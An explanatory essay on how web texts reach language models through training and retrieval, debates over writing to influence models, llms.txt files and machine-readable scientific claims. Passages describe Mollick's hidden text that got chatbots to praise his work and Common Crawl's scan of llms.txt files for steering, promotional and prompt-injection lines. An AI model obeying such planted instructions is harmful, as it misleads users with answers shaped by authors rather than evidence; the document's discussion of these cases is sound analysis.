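# Writing for language models, and how models should weigh what authors tell them

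## How a text reaches a language model, and what its author controls

A language model is a program that writes by predicting the next piece of text, one piece at a time. People now ask these models many of the questions they used to type into a search box, and the answers draw on news stories, product pages, scientific papers and forum posts that other people wrote. Some of those authors now write with models in mind. For example, a shop rewords its product page in the hope that ChatGPT will quote it, a software company posts a plain-text index of its manual for models to read, and a research group publishes its findings as database records alongside the prose.

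Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the commercial practice of changing a page so that answer engines retrieve, cite or use it more. An answer engine searches the web and has a language model write an answer, usually with citations. Perplexity is one, and so is ChatGPT when it searches. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO in a paper they first released in November 2023. By July 2026, Martinez (2026) had reviewed 45 studies of GEO in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*.

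A text can reach a model through training or retrieval. In training, the text changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes, and the effect lasts as long as people use that model. In retrieval, a system selects the text while the model is answering and adds it to the context, the material the model can read as it writes, and the effect lasts for one answer.

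### The training route

During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next piece with what the author wrote, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the prediction more accurate. It repeats this over trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). One page among billions usually changes the parameters very little, and the finished model can't look the page up. The page's effect is a change in the model's tendencies, such as how likely it is to mention a certain brand when the subject is water filters. This is why a model can name a company without a web page in its input.

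Most developers don't publish how they prepare their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Its report on the open model family *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the team processed web pages. They started with 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive, the last taken in December 2024, and extracted the text from the HTML. Filters then removed pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, spam phrases or internal repetition, and pages not in English. This cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The team then deleted exact copies, kept only the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-copies, and thinned out long passages that recurred across the collection, which left about 9.7 billion documents.

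A classifier, a small program that sorts text, then gave every surviving page a quality score. The team had trained it on chat transcripts, instruction data and plain-language explanations as good examples, and on general web text as bad ones, so a high score means roughly that a page resembles the good examples. The score and the page's topic determined how often the model would see the page. In one illustrative curve from the report, the lowest-scoring 40% of the text is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

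An author with a page in that archive controlled little besides the words. Anything that existed only in the markup probably disappeared at the first step, and the developer set every threshold in the later steps. Keyword stuffing could even get a text excluded, since the team dropped documents from its separate collection of academic PDFs when spam or search-optimization keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words.

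The large commercial developers describe their pipelines in much less detail, mostly in summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists Common Crawl and the company's own crawling among the sources, with filtering for quality and removal of duplicates. It also lists captions, alt text (the written description attached to an image) and other descriptive text, so some of what authors write outside the visible page enters the training data. Collection ended in August 2025 and the model went on the European market that December, so a page first published in October 2025 came too late for its training. The delay varies between models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives July 2026 for both the newest data and the release.

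Authors also can't easily find out whether their work is in a model's training data. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab reviewed 39 of these summaries and found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

An author can refuse collection through a site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers, the programs that collect pages, where they may not go. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate crawlers for training and search, so a site can admit one and block the other. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search, while Anthropic uses ClaudeBot and Claude-SearchBot. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic also began to recognize a general machine-readable signal for "no AI training". Both companies also have an agent that visits a page live when a user's question calls for it, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt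 rules may not apply to those visits. Blocking ClaudeBot covers only a site's future material. No setting obliges a developer to train on a page.

### The retrieval route

Retrieval is quicker, and outsiders can observe more of it. For example, a small firm that sells water filters might have a page about removing lead, and somebody might ask an answer engine which filter removes lead from tap water.

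The engine may not search at all. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts. Developers can make Claude search more or less readily. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on themselves, as OpenAI explains in *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. If no search runs, the firm's page can affect the answer only through what the model learned in training.

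If a search does run, the query often differs from the question the person typed. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and follow up with "CHS-114 conference 2025". It may also add details it remembers about the user, such as that they are vegan. Google calls its version "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. A question about a lawn full of weeds becomes several simultaneous searches, including one for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, logged the searches behind answers from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and describe both as rewriting the question anew for every answer. So the filter firm is competing on queries that it never sees and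 that change from one answer to the next.

The queries go to an index, a stored collection of pages that a search company has already crawled. For its AI features, Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet, and that the site be included in those features. OpenAI asks sites to let OAI-SearchBot crawl them, and otherwise says only that ranking depends on multiple factors and that it guarantees no site a place. Ranking may take more than one round. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a test environment for GEO methods, models the process as a retriever that gathers candidates, a reranker that reorders them, and a generator that writes the answer from the top few.

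Next the system extracts text from the web pages and puts it into the model's context. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) treats this extraction as a separate stage, which seems correct, because a page is of little use to the model if the parser misses its main text. How much of the page the model then reads depends on the product. Anthropic's basic search tool loads every result into Claude's context. In newer versions, Claude first writes and runs code to filter the results, and only what passes the filter goes in. Each result comes with its address, its title and the date the site was last updated. Some of OpenAI's models can also open a page and search within it.

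The model then writes an answer with citations. In Anthropic's tool, each citation includes the source's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited passage. The whole cycle can repeat several times before the answer is finished.

A citation doesn't show how much an answer used the cited page, which may have supplied every fact in a paragraph or very little. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) distinguishes selection, where the engine picks a page as a source, from absorption, where the page supplies language, evidence or structure to the answer. Martinez notes that an engine can also paraphrase a source without linking to it.

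### The citation identity

Martinez writes the retrieval route as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search runs) × Pr(retrieved, given search) × Pr(cited, given retrieved)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds as long as the engine cites only pages that its search returned, not web addresses that the model recalls from memory. The third term covers both ranking and the filling of the context, so a page ranked fortieth counts as retrieved but is unlikely to be cited.

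Now put in some numbers for the filter firm. They are invented. Say the engine runs a search 60% of the time when it gets the question about lead. When it searches, it retrieves the firm's page one time in ten, and when it has retrieved the page, it cites it 30% of the time. Then

0.6 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.018

or 18 answers in every thousand.

The firm hires a consultant, who rewrites the page. The rewrite is good, in the sense that a model with the new page in its context is 40% more likely to cite it, so the third term goes from 0.30 to 0.42. But the consultant also cut some plain sentences that happened to match what the engine searches for, and retrieval drops from 0.10 to 0.07. The new figure is

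0.6 × 0.07 × 0.42 = 0.0176

which is slightly worse than before. If the consultant had tested the rewrite by handing both versions straight to a model, the test would have shown a 40% gain, and it would have been right about the thing it measured. The break-even point is easy to find. A gain of 40% in the last term makes up for a fall in retrieval to 0.10/1.4, or about 0.071, and no further.

The first term depends on the question and the engine, and the firm can do almost nothing about it. With these numbers, even a page that every search returned and every resulting answer cited would appear in only 60% of answers, because no search runs for the other 40%. The term is also easy to leave out by accident. Anyone who discards the answers in which no search ran will calculate the original page's citation rate as 0.03 instead of 0.018, an error Martinez specifically warns against.

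### What an author can change

For an author who cares about both routes, wording matters most because both routes carry the words. The firm can put the question about lead in its title, add a measured removal rate, or drop the slogans. It can change the layout by breaking the page into short sections, adding a table, or adding a block of questions and answers. It can also add markup, the code behind the visible page. This includes tags from schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labeling things like a product, its price or the author of a text.

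The firm can also add side files outside the page, such as llms.txt, a proposed text file at the root of a website that lists and describes the site's pages for language models. It can publish companion records such as structured claims, each of which gives a single assertion and its scope, evidence and identifier in machine-readable fields. Google tells site owners that its search doesn't require special files, special markup or text rewritten for AI systems, but this advice covers only Google's products.

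The firm can also add statements about the document itself, such as "updated November 2026", "reviewed by a chemist" or "high confidence". These are self-asserted metadata, which means anything in a document about the document itself that its author could write whether or not it was true. Dates, credentials, confidence levels and the words "peer reviewed" are all examples.

The definition does not imply that the author is lying. If the firm did send its filter to an outside laboratory, "independently tested" is true, and a customer would want to know it. But a competitor that skipped the laboratory can print the same two words for free, so a model that has only the two firms' pages cannot tell the firms apart by that phrase.

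Some signs are harder for the firm to produce because other people control them. Other sites choose whether to link to the page. The laboratory can publish its own report, which counts as independent if it isn't based on the firm's press release. A track record, meaning how often later checks confirmed a source's earlier claims, takes time to build.

A claim's provenance is where it came from and whose hands it passed through. An author can assert it, or the engine can check it independently. If the firm's page gives the removal rate "according to the laboratory", that is still the firm's word. To get the laboratory's word, the engine has to fetch the number directly from the laboratory's own site. Likewise, a "last updated" date copied from the page is the author's claim, but an engine can confirm that the text changed by comparing its own crawls from March and November.

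The site a statement appears on doesn't settle whether it is self-asserted. A firm can dictate a paid forum post on somebody else's site, and Google's guide warns against seeking such "inauthentic mentions". How much a sign supports a claim depends on whether the author could have produced it if the claim were false, and how much money or effort that would have taken.

Does formatting a text for models make them retrieve, cite or believe it more often? And how much should that formatting count when a model weighs what an author has told it? A text's influence on models could easily differ from the weight it deserves. The phrase "independently tested" might influence models a great deal and deserve almost no weight, while the laboratory's report, in an awkward PDF with no markup, might deserve a lot of weight but never be retrieved.

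## The case for writing to inform or persuade models

The filter firm writes for language models because it wants customers. Other authors have nothing to sell but want the models to know something or to agree with them. Most of these authors think more about training than about search.

George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen wrote in his Bloomberg column *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025) that he had begun to count AIs as part of his audience. He thinks anyone who has ever posted on social media should do the same. Much of the argument comes from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern argues that people who don't write are erasing their facts, values and preferences from future models. Cowen had already shared this argument with readers of Marginal Revolution in *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you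 write?* (2024).

In October 2025 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans described people who write for language models in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*. (A shoggoth is an H. P. Lovecraft monster and a joking name for a language model.) He found few so far, and most of what they do is mundane. Cowen recommends making work free to read, and thinks authors can skip the background because the models already have it. Cowen (2026) offers the text of a book as a PDF, an e-book and a Markdown file for import into an AI tool, and New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) also mentions an online AI version. Gwern uploads source code with long explanations of why it works the way it does. Kagan-Kans reports that publicists recommend clear structure and as many headings as possible.

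Scott Alexander read the essay and was mostly doubtful. *Writing For The AIs*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, separates three aims: teaching models what you know, convincing them of what you believe, and giving them enough of yourself to imitate or even recreate you.

### Teaching models what you know

Cowen already uses language models at least ten times as much as he uses Google, and he expects many more people to do the same. A correction that reaches the models therefore also reaches the people who ask them questions.

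In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, Sean Goedecke bases his whole case on reaching people through models. He blogs about software engineering, doesn't do it for money, and is equally happy for people to get his ideas from his site, a colleague or a chatbot. His example is "glue work", a term that Tanya Reilly popularized for the under-rewarded job of coordinating a team. He says GPT-5 immediately uses the term when asked about coordination work. He advises writing more and avoiding paywalls and pages that need JavaScript to display, but sees no reason to change one's style.

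Alexander agrees that this works for now. GPT sometimes refers him to his own old posts, and he would be pleased if it also sent the next thousand people with the same question to them. But he expects this to last only a few years, because his posts often review published evidence, and a model that can do that itself won't need his reviews.

That seems right about reviews but much less so about other writing. A model with the underlying studies can redo a summary of them, but it can't supply a measurement that only the author took. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten added that good explainers draw on experience they have usually never written down. In the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* of August 2024, Gwern said he was trying to write more about preferences, desires and judgments, because an AI couldn't supply those for him even in principle.

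It is harder to tell whether models learn an author's ideas from the author's own text. In March 2026 Justin Weinberg discussed Cowen's column in *Influential Ideas in an AI Era*, a post on Daily Nous, his site for philosophers. He quoted the philosopher Craig Warmke, who writes partly to influence language models and can't understand academics who would rather have a $100 check. Andrew Richmond replied in the comments that almost nobody would gain such influence by writing for models. He argued that Cowen's ideas show up in what models write because huge numbers of people cite him and argue about him, and their text far outweighs anything he contributed himself. On this view, an author who wants the same influence should try to convince humans.

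Goedecke concedes the factual part of this. Far more people know the phrase "glue work" than have read Reilly, and models train on much more discussion of a famous post than on the post itself. He keeps writing because people need something to discuss. He and Richmond therefore barely disagree about popular subjects, where writing for AI amounts to writing as usual and publishing it without a paywall.

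They should disagree about obscure subjects. Suppose the web has only one page on how well a certain filter removes lead from very hard water, and no other discussion to outweigh it. A question like this, with little or no reliable text about it, is called a data void. Richmond makes exceptions for users who ask about an author by name and for fields where the author is extremely well known. He should probably make another for data voids, although one page may be too little for a model to learn anything lasting. Search also needs an exception, because a retrieved page goes straight into the context however rare it was in training.

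### Convincing models of what you believe

Alexander's example is an essay in favor of atheism. Would a future model trained on it be more likely to be an atheist?

Alexander's first answer is no, because he thinks later training will override the essay's influence. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of the answers they want and on comparisons between better and worse ones. He expects companies to use this training to make models neutral on religion, which is too sensitive a subject to leave to whatever the web contained. Even if no company targets religion, he thinks training a model for something else, such as helpfulness, will also change its religious opinions.

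Alexander then supposes that he is wrong about this, and considers two kinds of model. One holds a weighted average of all the opinions in its training text, so a single essay about God would have very little effect on it. The other reasons through the question itself, and a superintelligent model would soon get further than the essay could take it. One essay would matter only if it carried some weight against millions of sloppy Reddit comments and thousands of journal articles, and if it contained something the model wouldn't have worked out alone. Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would give that result.

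The averaging case is easy to put into algebra. Say there are N texts on a question, and their average stance is m, on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favor). Somebody adds k new texts that are fully in favor. The average then rises by

k(1 − m) / (N + k)

With a million texts, evenly split so that m = 0, one essay moves the average by about a millionth, and 5,000 new texts move it by about 0.005. But with only 20 texts, also evenly split, one essay moves it by 1/21, or about 0.048, nearly ten times as much as the 5,000 texts did. These numbers are invented, and training isn't a plain average (the Olmo team repeated some pages and dropped others), but whatever the details, one essay has more influence when N is smaller. Alexander chose a question that people have written about for millennia, and his argument is much weaker for a question that few people have written about.

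The figure of 5,000 comes from a real attempt by Silverbook, who worried in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* that fiction about treacherous machines teaches models to be treacherous. He roughly guessed that a training set has about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI behaves well in only 300 million of them. A machine-written novel of 100,000 words costs a few dollars, so he could double the 300 million for about $7,000. The grants program of Alexander's own blog gave him some of the money. *Silicon Morality Plays* describes the 5,000 novels he then released, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion. *Special Persona Training* reports mildly positive results from a test of a later batch of stories, although blunt repetition seemed to work better.

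*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on Alexander's first step, that later training decides the outcome. The team estimated the political stances in the training documents of three open models, then had the models respond to 239 policy statements, many times each and in different wordings. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the documents and in the answers correlated at 0.88. The correlation was present in most of the models before any later training, and it persisted through the later training of Olmo 3, the only one of the three whose later stages the team could study.

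So later training doesn't automatically erase what a model learned from the corpus. But this is weaker evidence against Alexander than it looks. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in Olmo's main corpus and by about 6.3 to 1 in the first stage of its later training. Both leaned the same way, so the result doesn't show which would prevail if they leaned in opposite directions. Alexander was also talking about companies that set out to make a model neutral, and Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that intentional alignment may be an exception. And a correlation with the whole corpus isn't evidence that a single essay has any effect; if anything, it fits the averaging case.

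Developers can overrule an author. Patrick Lin, another commenter at Daily Nous, pointed out that Elon Musk could have Grok tuned never to promote research he dislikes, and the researcher might never know. David Wallace replied that search engine owners could do most of this too.

The remaining case is a model that thinks for itself. One reader at Astral Codex Ten asked whether Alexander had argued against writing anything at all. Someone replied that human readers aren't superintelligent and haven't read everything, so an essay can still show them something new. Another commenter extended this to AIs on the way to superintelligence, which also have to learn from somebody. So there is a period when a model can recognize a good argument it wouldn't have found, much as people can follow a proof they could never have come up with. This looks like the sweet spot Alexander asked for, though it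 narrows as models improve.

Whether an essay from that period has any lasting effect is more speculative. Gwern thinks it could, because models increasingly generate training data for their successors, and a text included at the start might change the whole trajectory. Kagan-Kans says nobody knows whether influence compounds or dilutes as AI gets smarter. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher he interviewed for The American Scholar, called the amount of influence that would remain if it dilutes "rather uninspiring".

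Cowen also suggests being nice to the AIs. He reasons that people tend to cite those who cite them, and models learn from what people write, so models might favor authors who treat them as important. He calls this conjecture. Goedecke thinks it would help no more than being nice to Google.

A cruder version worked for a while. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, put hidden text on the website for his book *Co-Intelligence* telling any AI to say that AIs everywhere greatly respected his work, and chatbots often said so. He reports in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, on One Useful Thing, that the trick has stopped working. For his next book, he made an open page for AI agents and used software to test versions of it on dozens of models. An early draft had a line telling the AI to buy its human the book. Mollick changed it after GPT-5.5's feedback compared it to a prompt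 injection, an instruction planted in a document to take control of a model.

### Letting models model you

Cowen thinks writing for AIs is probably an author's best chance at intellectual immortality. Great-grandchildren who want to know what he thought could ask a model instead of paging through old books. He advises authors who want this to publish on many subjects and to include what upsets them and what they treasure. The Common Reader's *Is writing for AI the future of writing* places this hope in the tradition of Horace and other poets who wanted their work to outlast bronze. One of its readers complained that chatbots still default to their own kind of prose and push every essay toward sounding like a business memo.

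Gwern expects more than an imitation. He thinks a future AI could recover a person's stable traits from almost any large body of writing, but not unrecorded details such as memories or an opinion of some film. "If it wasn't written down, it wasn't written down," he says in the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. He also thinks that models already treat people according to their record. He says that later models from several companies were hostile to the journalist Kevin Roose because of his published conversation with Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot, which made news in 2023. If so, the case also supports Richmond's argument, since other people wrote much of the text about that conversation.

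This aim gives Alexander the creeps, though he has no practical objection to it. AI imitations of his style reproduce the quirks he likes least, and he doubts that a copy built from his posts would really be him, because many people have similar opinions and a similar style.

The only part of writing for AIs that tempts Scott Alexander is that a model of him might shift an AI toward his values. Some of those values are basic rules that let people live together, such as freedom and fairness, and an AI that consults dead bloggers must already have them. The rest are his own ideas of a good life, which as a liberal he doesn't think he should impose on anyone. He can imagine an AI holding an election on some open moral question and including the dead, but he could vote in it by leaving a short list of opinions, without a career of writing.

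Kagan-Kans offers a version of Pascal's wager. If digital resurrection is possible, a written record might give its author near-infinite life. If not, the author has lost some time and left something for humans to read. The wager assumes that the author wants to be resurrected, and Kagan-Kans says that anyone who would hate it should stop writing altogether.

### Facts, arguments and votes

Gwern likes to compare writing to voting. Each text is a vote on what models become, and people who don't write give up their say. The comparison is fair for preferences. If a million people write that they like quiet streets, the number matters, because the question is what people like.

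For a factual question, such as whether a filter removes lead, one careful measurement is better evidence than a million posts, and anyone with a laboratory can repeat it. Readers can check a new fact, even though a model doesn't check anything during training.

Readers can check an argument too, by following its steps, but they only need to do this once because every copy has the same steps. If extra copies make a model more likely to accept the conclusion, that is because the author had the stamina or budget to produce them, not because the argument is good. Exact copies probably won't have this effect, since developers delete them. Thousands of differently worded texts are harder to filter out, and a model can now write them for a few dollars each.

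Agreement counts for something when people reach it separately, and so does effort. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that if an expert wrote a text, that is some evidence that the view is worth thinking about, and better evidence than if a language model had generated it. Even a large number of generated essays provides very little evidence of this kind, because nobody had to find each one worth writing.

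### What each side predicts

If Cowen and Goedecke are right, an idea published on a free page should appear in models' answers more often than the same idea behind a paywall. The effect should be largest where little else has been written on the subject. If Gwern is also right, text from early training sets should keep or gain influence in later generations of models.

If Alexander's main argument is right, two models with different training text but the same later training will give much the same answer to a sensitive question. If each model's answer still leans toward its own training text, later training doesn't determine the answer to that question. His averaging case implies that many new texts on a much-discussed question could change a model's answer even if a single essay couldn't.

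Testing Richmond's objection would require a different experiment, with one model trained on everything except the author's own pages and another trained on the author's pages without anyone else's discussion of them. If he is right, the first model will explain the author's ideas almost as well as a model trained on everything, and the second will barely be able to explain them.

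## The case for machine-readable files and structured claims

Cowen and Goedecke mostly tell authors to write prose and leave it free to read. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI lab Answer.AI, thinks ordinary web pages are poorly suited to models, however good the prose, because their designers had human readers in mind. He wants websites to publish a second version for machines. Some scientists want the same for research papers, and would also split each paper into separate claims with the evidence attached.

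### What llms.txt is

A programmer who wants a model to answer questions about a website has to choose which text to put in the model's context. They could include every page on the site, or a few pages plus the outside sources those pages rely on. For a software library, they could perhaps include the source code too. Howard (2024) argues in */llms.txt* that "site authors know best" and should publish a list of what to include themselves.

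The llms.txt file holds that list in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and links. Only the title is compulsory. After it come a short summary, any general notes, and groups of links with a few words about each. The water filter firm's file might look like this:

```
  # Example Filters

  > We make under-sink water filters for homes. All test
  > results are for new cartridges.

  ## Test results

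  - [Lead removal](/tests/lead.md): measurements at three
    levels of water hardness

  ## Optional

  - [Company history](/about.md)
```

Howard also asks sites to publish a Markdown copy of each useful page, without the menus, ads and scripts. The links in this example go to such copies, so a model can find the lead figures by reading the short file and following one link.

Listing a page in llms.txt, or leaving it out, doesn't change who can access it, as specification.website's */llms.txt* explains. A firm that wants to keep a crawler away still needs robots.txt, which people often confuse with llms.txt.

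In August 2026 Howard revised the proposal as *The /llms.txt file, v2*. Under the first version, an agent (a model that can take actions, such as opening pages or running code) had to guess whether a site had the file. Now each page can carry standard links to the llms.txt file that covers it and to its own Markdown copy. A file can also sit in a subfolder and cover only the pages below it, so the firm could describe its manuals separately from its shop. The "Optional" heading, which in the first version marked a section that software assembling contexts could drop automatically, is now only a convention.

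Howard writes in *Changes* (2026), his notes on the revision, that coding agents use the files "reliably". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish llms.txt files for their own developer documentation. But according to specification.website, no model vendor discloses whether its crawlers read other sites' files, so the best evidence comes from server logs.

### Who requests the files

Ahrefs sells software for search engine optimization (SEO), and many websites use its analytics. In *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, Linehan (2026) examined the May 2026 traffic of 137,210 of those websites' domains. She found that 28% published an llms.txt file, and that 97% of those files received no requests that month from bots or people.

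Linehan treats the 28% as an upper bound, since Ahrefs's customers care more about search than most site owners do. Other counts are lower. Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) confirmed a file on 9.3% of the 1,000 top-ranked domains in September, but couldn't determine whether another 474 had one, so the true share could be as high as 56.7%.

The remaining 3% of files, on about 1,100 domains, received some 22,000 requests between them:

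| Who requested the file | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| SEO audit tools | 21.7% |
| Unidentified programs | 14.9% |
| General web crawlers, such as Googlebot | 13.1% |
| Tools that score, catalog or study llms.txt files | 12.1% |
| Tools that record what technology a site uses | 11.6% |
| AI agents and services built for them | 10.5% |
| AI training crawlers | 5.3% |
| People | 4% |
| Bots that make link previews for chat apps | 2.9% |
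| AI assistants opening a page for one user | 2.5% |
| AI search crawlers | 1.1% |

Almost half of the requests in the top row came from Ahrefs's own crawlers. AI search crawlers made 233 requests, or about one for every 165 published files. Linehan concludes that the file is "largely decoration" for anyone who wants to appear in ChatGPT or Perplexity, and I see no other way to read her numbers.

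Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requested the file more often than any AI search crawler or assistant did. Still, the coding agents Linehan could identify made only about one request for every 17 files. Others may be among the programs she couldn't identify, some of which use the default names of common programming tools. Howard's "reliably" and Linehan's 97% can both be right, because he is thinking mostly of software documentation and her sample covers sites of every kind. She didn't examine whether the agents' requests clustered on documentation pages.

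In Linehan's logs, no AI bot requested an llms.txt file that didn't exist. Bots seem to fetch the file only when something points them to it, and the logs are from three months before Howard's revision gave sites a standard way to point to it. Repeating her count in 2027 would be a fair test of the revision, but it would still measure only requests, and a bot can fetch a file without using anything in it.

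### What the files contain

Common Crawl, the public web archive, requested an llms.txt file from a large random sample of the sites it can reach, and 11.72% of the addresses returned text. Its report *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files, including some longer companion files.

Howard's argument depends on what a site's author knows, but in most cases the author didn't write the file. Templates account for 68% of the collection, and the site builder Wix alone produced 41%. About half of the files have the full structure Howard asks for. Nearly a quarter contain no links at all, although the format is mainly meant to provide them. One popular SEO plugin writes no summary and typically lists well over a hundred pages, which makes its files more like sitemaps. The collection also includes 14,711 files from unused domains at GoDaddy,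 a domain registrar. These have a title and a summary but no links, and they contain only a sales pitch for the domain.

Common Crawl also searched for text that tries to direct the model. It found mild steering, such as "focus on these pages", in 3,793 files, or 0.65%. Another 102 files contained promotional lines such as "always recommend our product". Ten matched the patterns of a serious prompt injection, but analysts read them and found that six were false alarms, including two pages from a blog about how language models work. The other four, including one that told the model to bark like a dog, looked like jokes or security tests.

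These counts are lower bounds, because a search for set phrases misses anything worded differently. They probably also miss ordinary boasting, such as a summary that calls a filter the most trusted in the country. Still, manipulation appears to be rare, perhaps because so few models read the files that there is little to gain from it. In that case, it would become more common if Howard's revision succeeds.

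Plain mistakes are more common. Over 136,000 of the addresses returned the site's robots.txt file instead of an llms.txt file, and 6.6% of the real llms.txt files contain rules about access or use that the format doesn't provide for. In 32 files, the site's owner said that Common Crawl's crawler was blocked. The analysts checked the robots.txt rules for 31 of those sites, and none blocked it. This error was easy to catch because the rules are at a known address, but a customer has no such place to check a claim to be "the most trusted".

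### Why scientists want separate claims

An index works well for a software manual, which already consists of short pages on single subjects. A research paper is harder to divide because it may make a dozen claims, scattered among background, hedges and guesses about what the results mean.

*paper.json* (Canedo, 2026) describes the problems an agent can have when it reads a paper. The agent may mistake a speculation for a finding. It may also overgeneralize, for example by saying that a method works in general when the paper only showed that it worked on one dataset. To reproduce a figure, the agent has to work out which script to run and with which settings.

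In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) took 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine learning papers and checked each one against the paper's PDF. The PDFs fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements. Papers also leave out most of the failures, so the next team or agent may repeat them.

Separate claims could also connect papers whose authors don't know about each other. In *The next unit of science*, Requarth (2026) describes two neuroscience papers about how connections between brain cells weaken. One found that the process needs a certain receptor at some connections but not others, and the other found that it needs the receptor. The papers covered different brain circuits and didn't cite each other. Read together, they suggest that the receptor's role depends on the circuit.

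In *Exploring AI’s potential for improving research engagement*, the journal eLife argues that research articles are too long for a language model's context. This is a weaker reason, and it is out of date, since current models can read several papers at once. A better argument is that reading whole papers costs more, because the model has to process far more text.

### From nanopublications to research packages

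The idea of publishing claims in machine-readable form is older than today's language models. In 2010 Paul Groth, Andrew Gibson and Jan Velterop described the nanopublication, a single scientific assertion published in machine-readable form with its provenance. In journalism, fact-checkers use ClaimReview, a schema.org format, to record a claim, who made it and their verdict. Kuhn (2022) describes a special issue of an existing journal whose papers looked normal but came with a second, formal version for machines.

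People had to write all of those records, but a language model can now extract them from finished papers. In *Science should be machine-readable*, Booeshaghi, Luebbert and Pachter (2026) did this for all of eLife with a system called OpenEval. According to a summary by Stougiannou (2026) with the same title, the system extracts a paper's claims, groups them by the result they support, and marks each result as supported, unsupported or uncertain. For 2,487 papers with public peer reviews, the team compared those verdicts with the human reviewers'.

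Requarth reports that OpenEval extracted nearly 2 million claims from about 16,000 papers and agreed with the reviewers 81% of the time. It assessed 93% of the claims in a paper, while the reviewers assessed 68%. The coverage is impressive, but the agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often each side said "supported". If both said it for 90% of results, independently and at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The 90% is invented, but a reader mentioned in a comment posted with the abstract that OpenEval found few unsupported claims.

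eLife also worked with the neuroscientist Zachary Mainen on claim trees, which add the links between claims. In Mainen (2026), in *Claim Graphs for eLife Neuroscience Papers*, each claim is one sentence about what one analysis showed. It comes with pointers to the figure, the data and the code, and a list of the other claims that it depends on. If one of those fails, a reader can see what else is in trouble. Mainen's prototype has 173 claims from ten papers.

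Canedo's paper.json is a small file that authors write to accompany a paper's PDF. It gives every claim a permanent identifier, such as C1. It also lists what the paper does not claim and the exact command that reproduces each figure. Canedo thinks an author could write a basic version in under an hour.

Liu and colleagues want to replace the paper as the main record of research. Their Agent-Native Research Artifact is a folder with four layers:

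- **Logic** contains the problem, the claims, and the experiments that are supposed to test them.
- **Code** contains the programs, with every setting explained.
- **Exploration** is a branching history of the project, dead ends included.
- **Evidence** contains the raw results.

Each claim links to its experiment, which links to the results. People who want a paper can have an agent write one from the folder.

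SPRA, described in *Do Agents Need a New Kind of Paper?* (2026) from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the newest and by far the largest of these designs. Language models extracted its records from 1,059,112 AI papers. Each record divides a paper into problems, contributions, components, experimental setups, measures and findings. Typed links connect these parts, so an agent can go from a finding to the measure behind it and then to the source passage.

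### One sentence as a record

One of Mainen's ten papers is about the striatum, a region deep in the brain. It reports that dopamine transporters, the proteins that clear dopamine away, cluster more in the lower striatum than in the upper. The identifier and statistics below are from Mainen's account, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
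| Identifier | dat-clustering-greater-in-vs | Whether it leads to exactly one claim |
| Statement | Transporters cluster more in the ventral (lower) striatum | Whether the paper says this |
| Result | p = 0.012, with samples of 12 and 13 | Whether the analysis gives these numbers |
| Data | Link to the measurements | Whether the link works and the data are complete |
| Code | Name of the analysis script | Whether it runs |
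| Scope | "Applies to the striatum generally" | Only asserted |
| Confidence | "High" | Only asserted |
| Importance | "Central to the paper's explanation" | Only asserted |

The checkable fields help expose a discrepancy. A log in the paper's code repository records an earlier attempt to reproduce the result, which gave p = 0.029 and had the two sample sizes swapped. Both p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the conclusion stands, but one of the two records must contain an error. Rerunning the code can confirm that the number follows from the data, but not that the researchers measured the tissue correctly.

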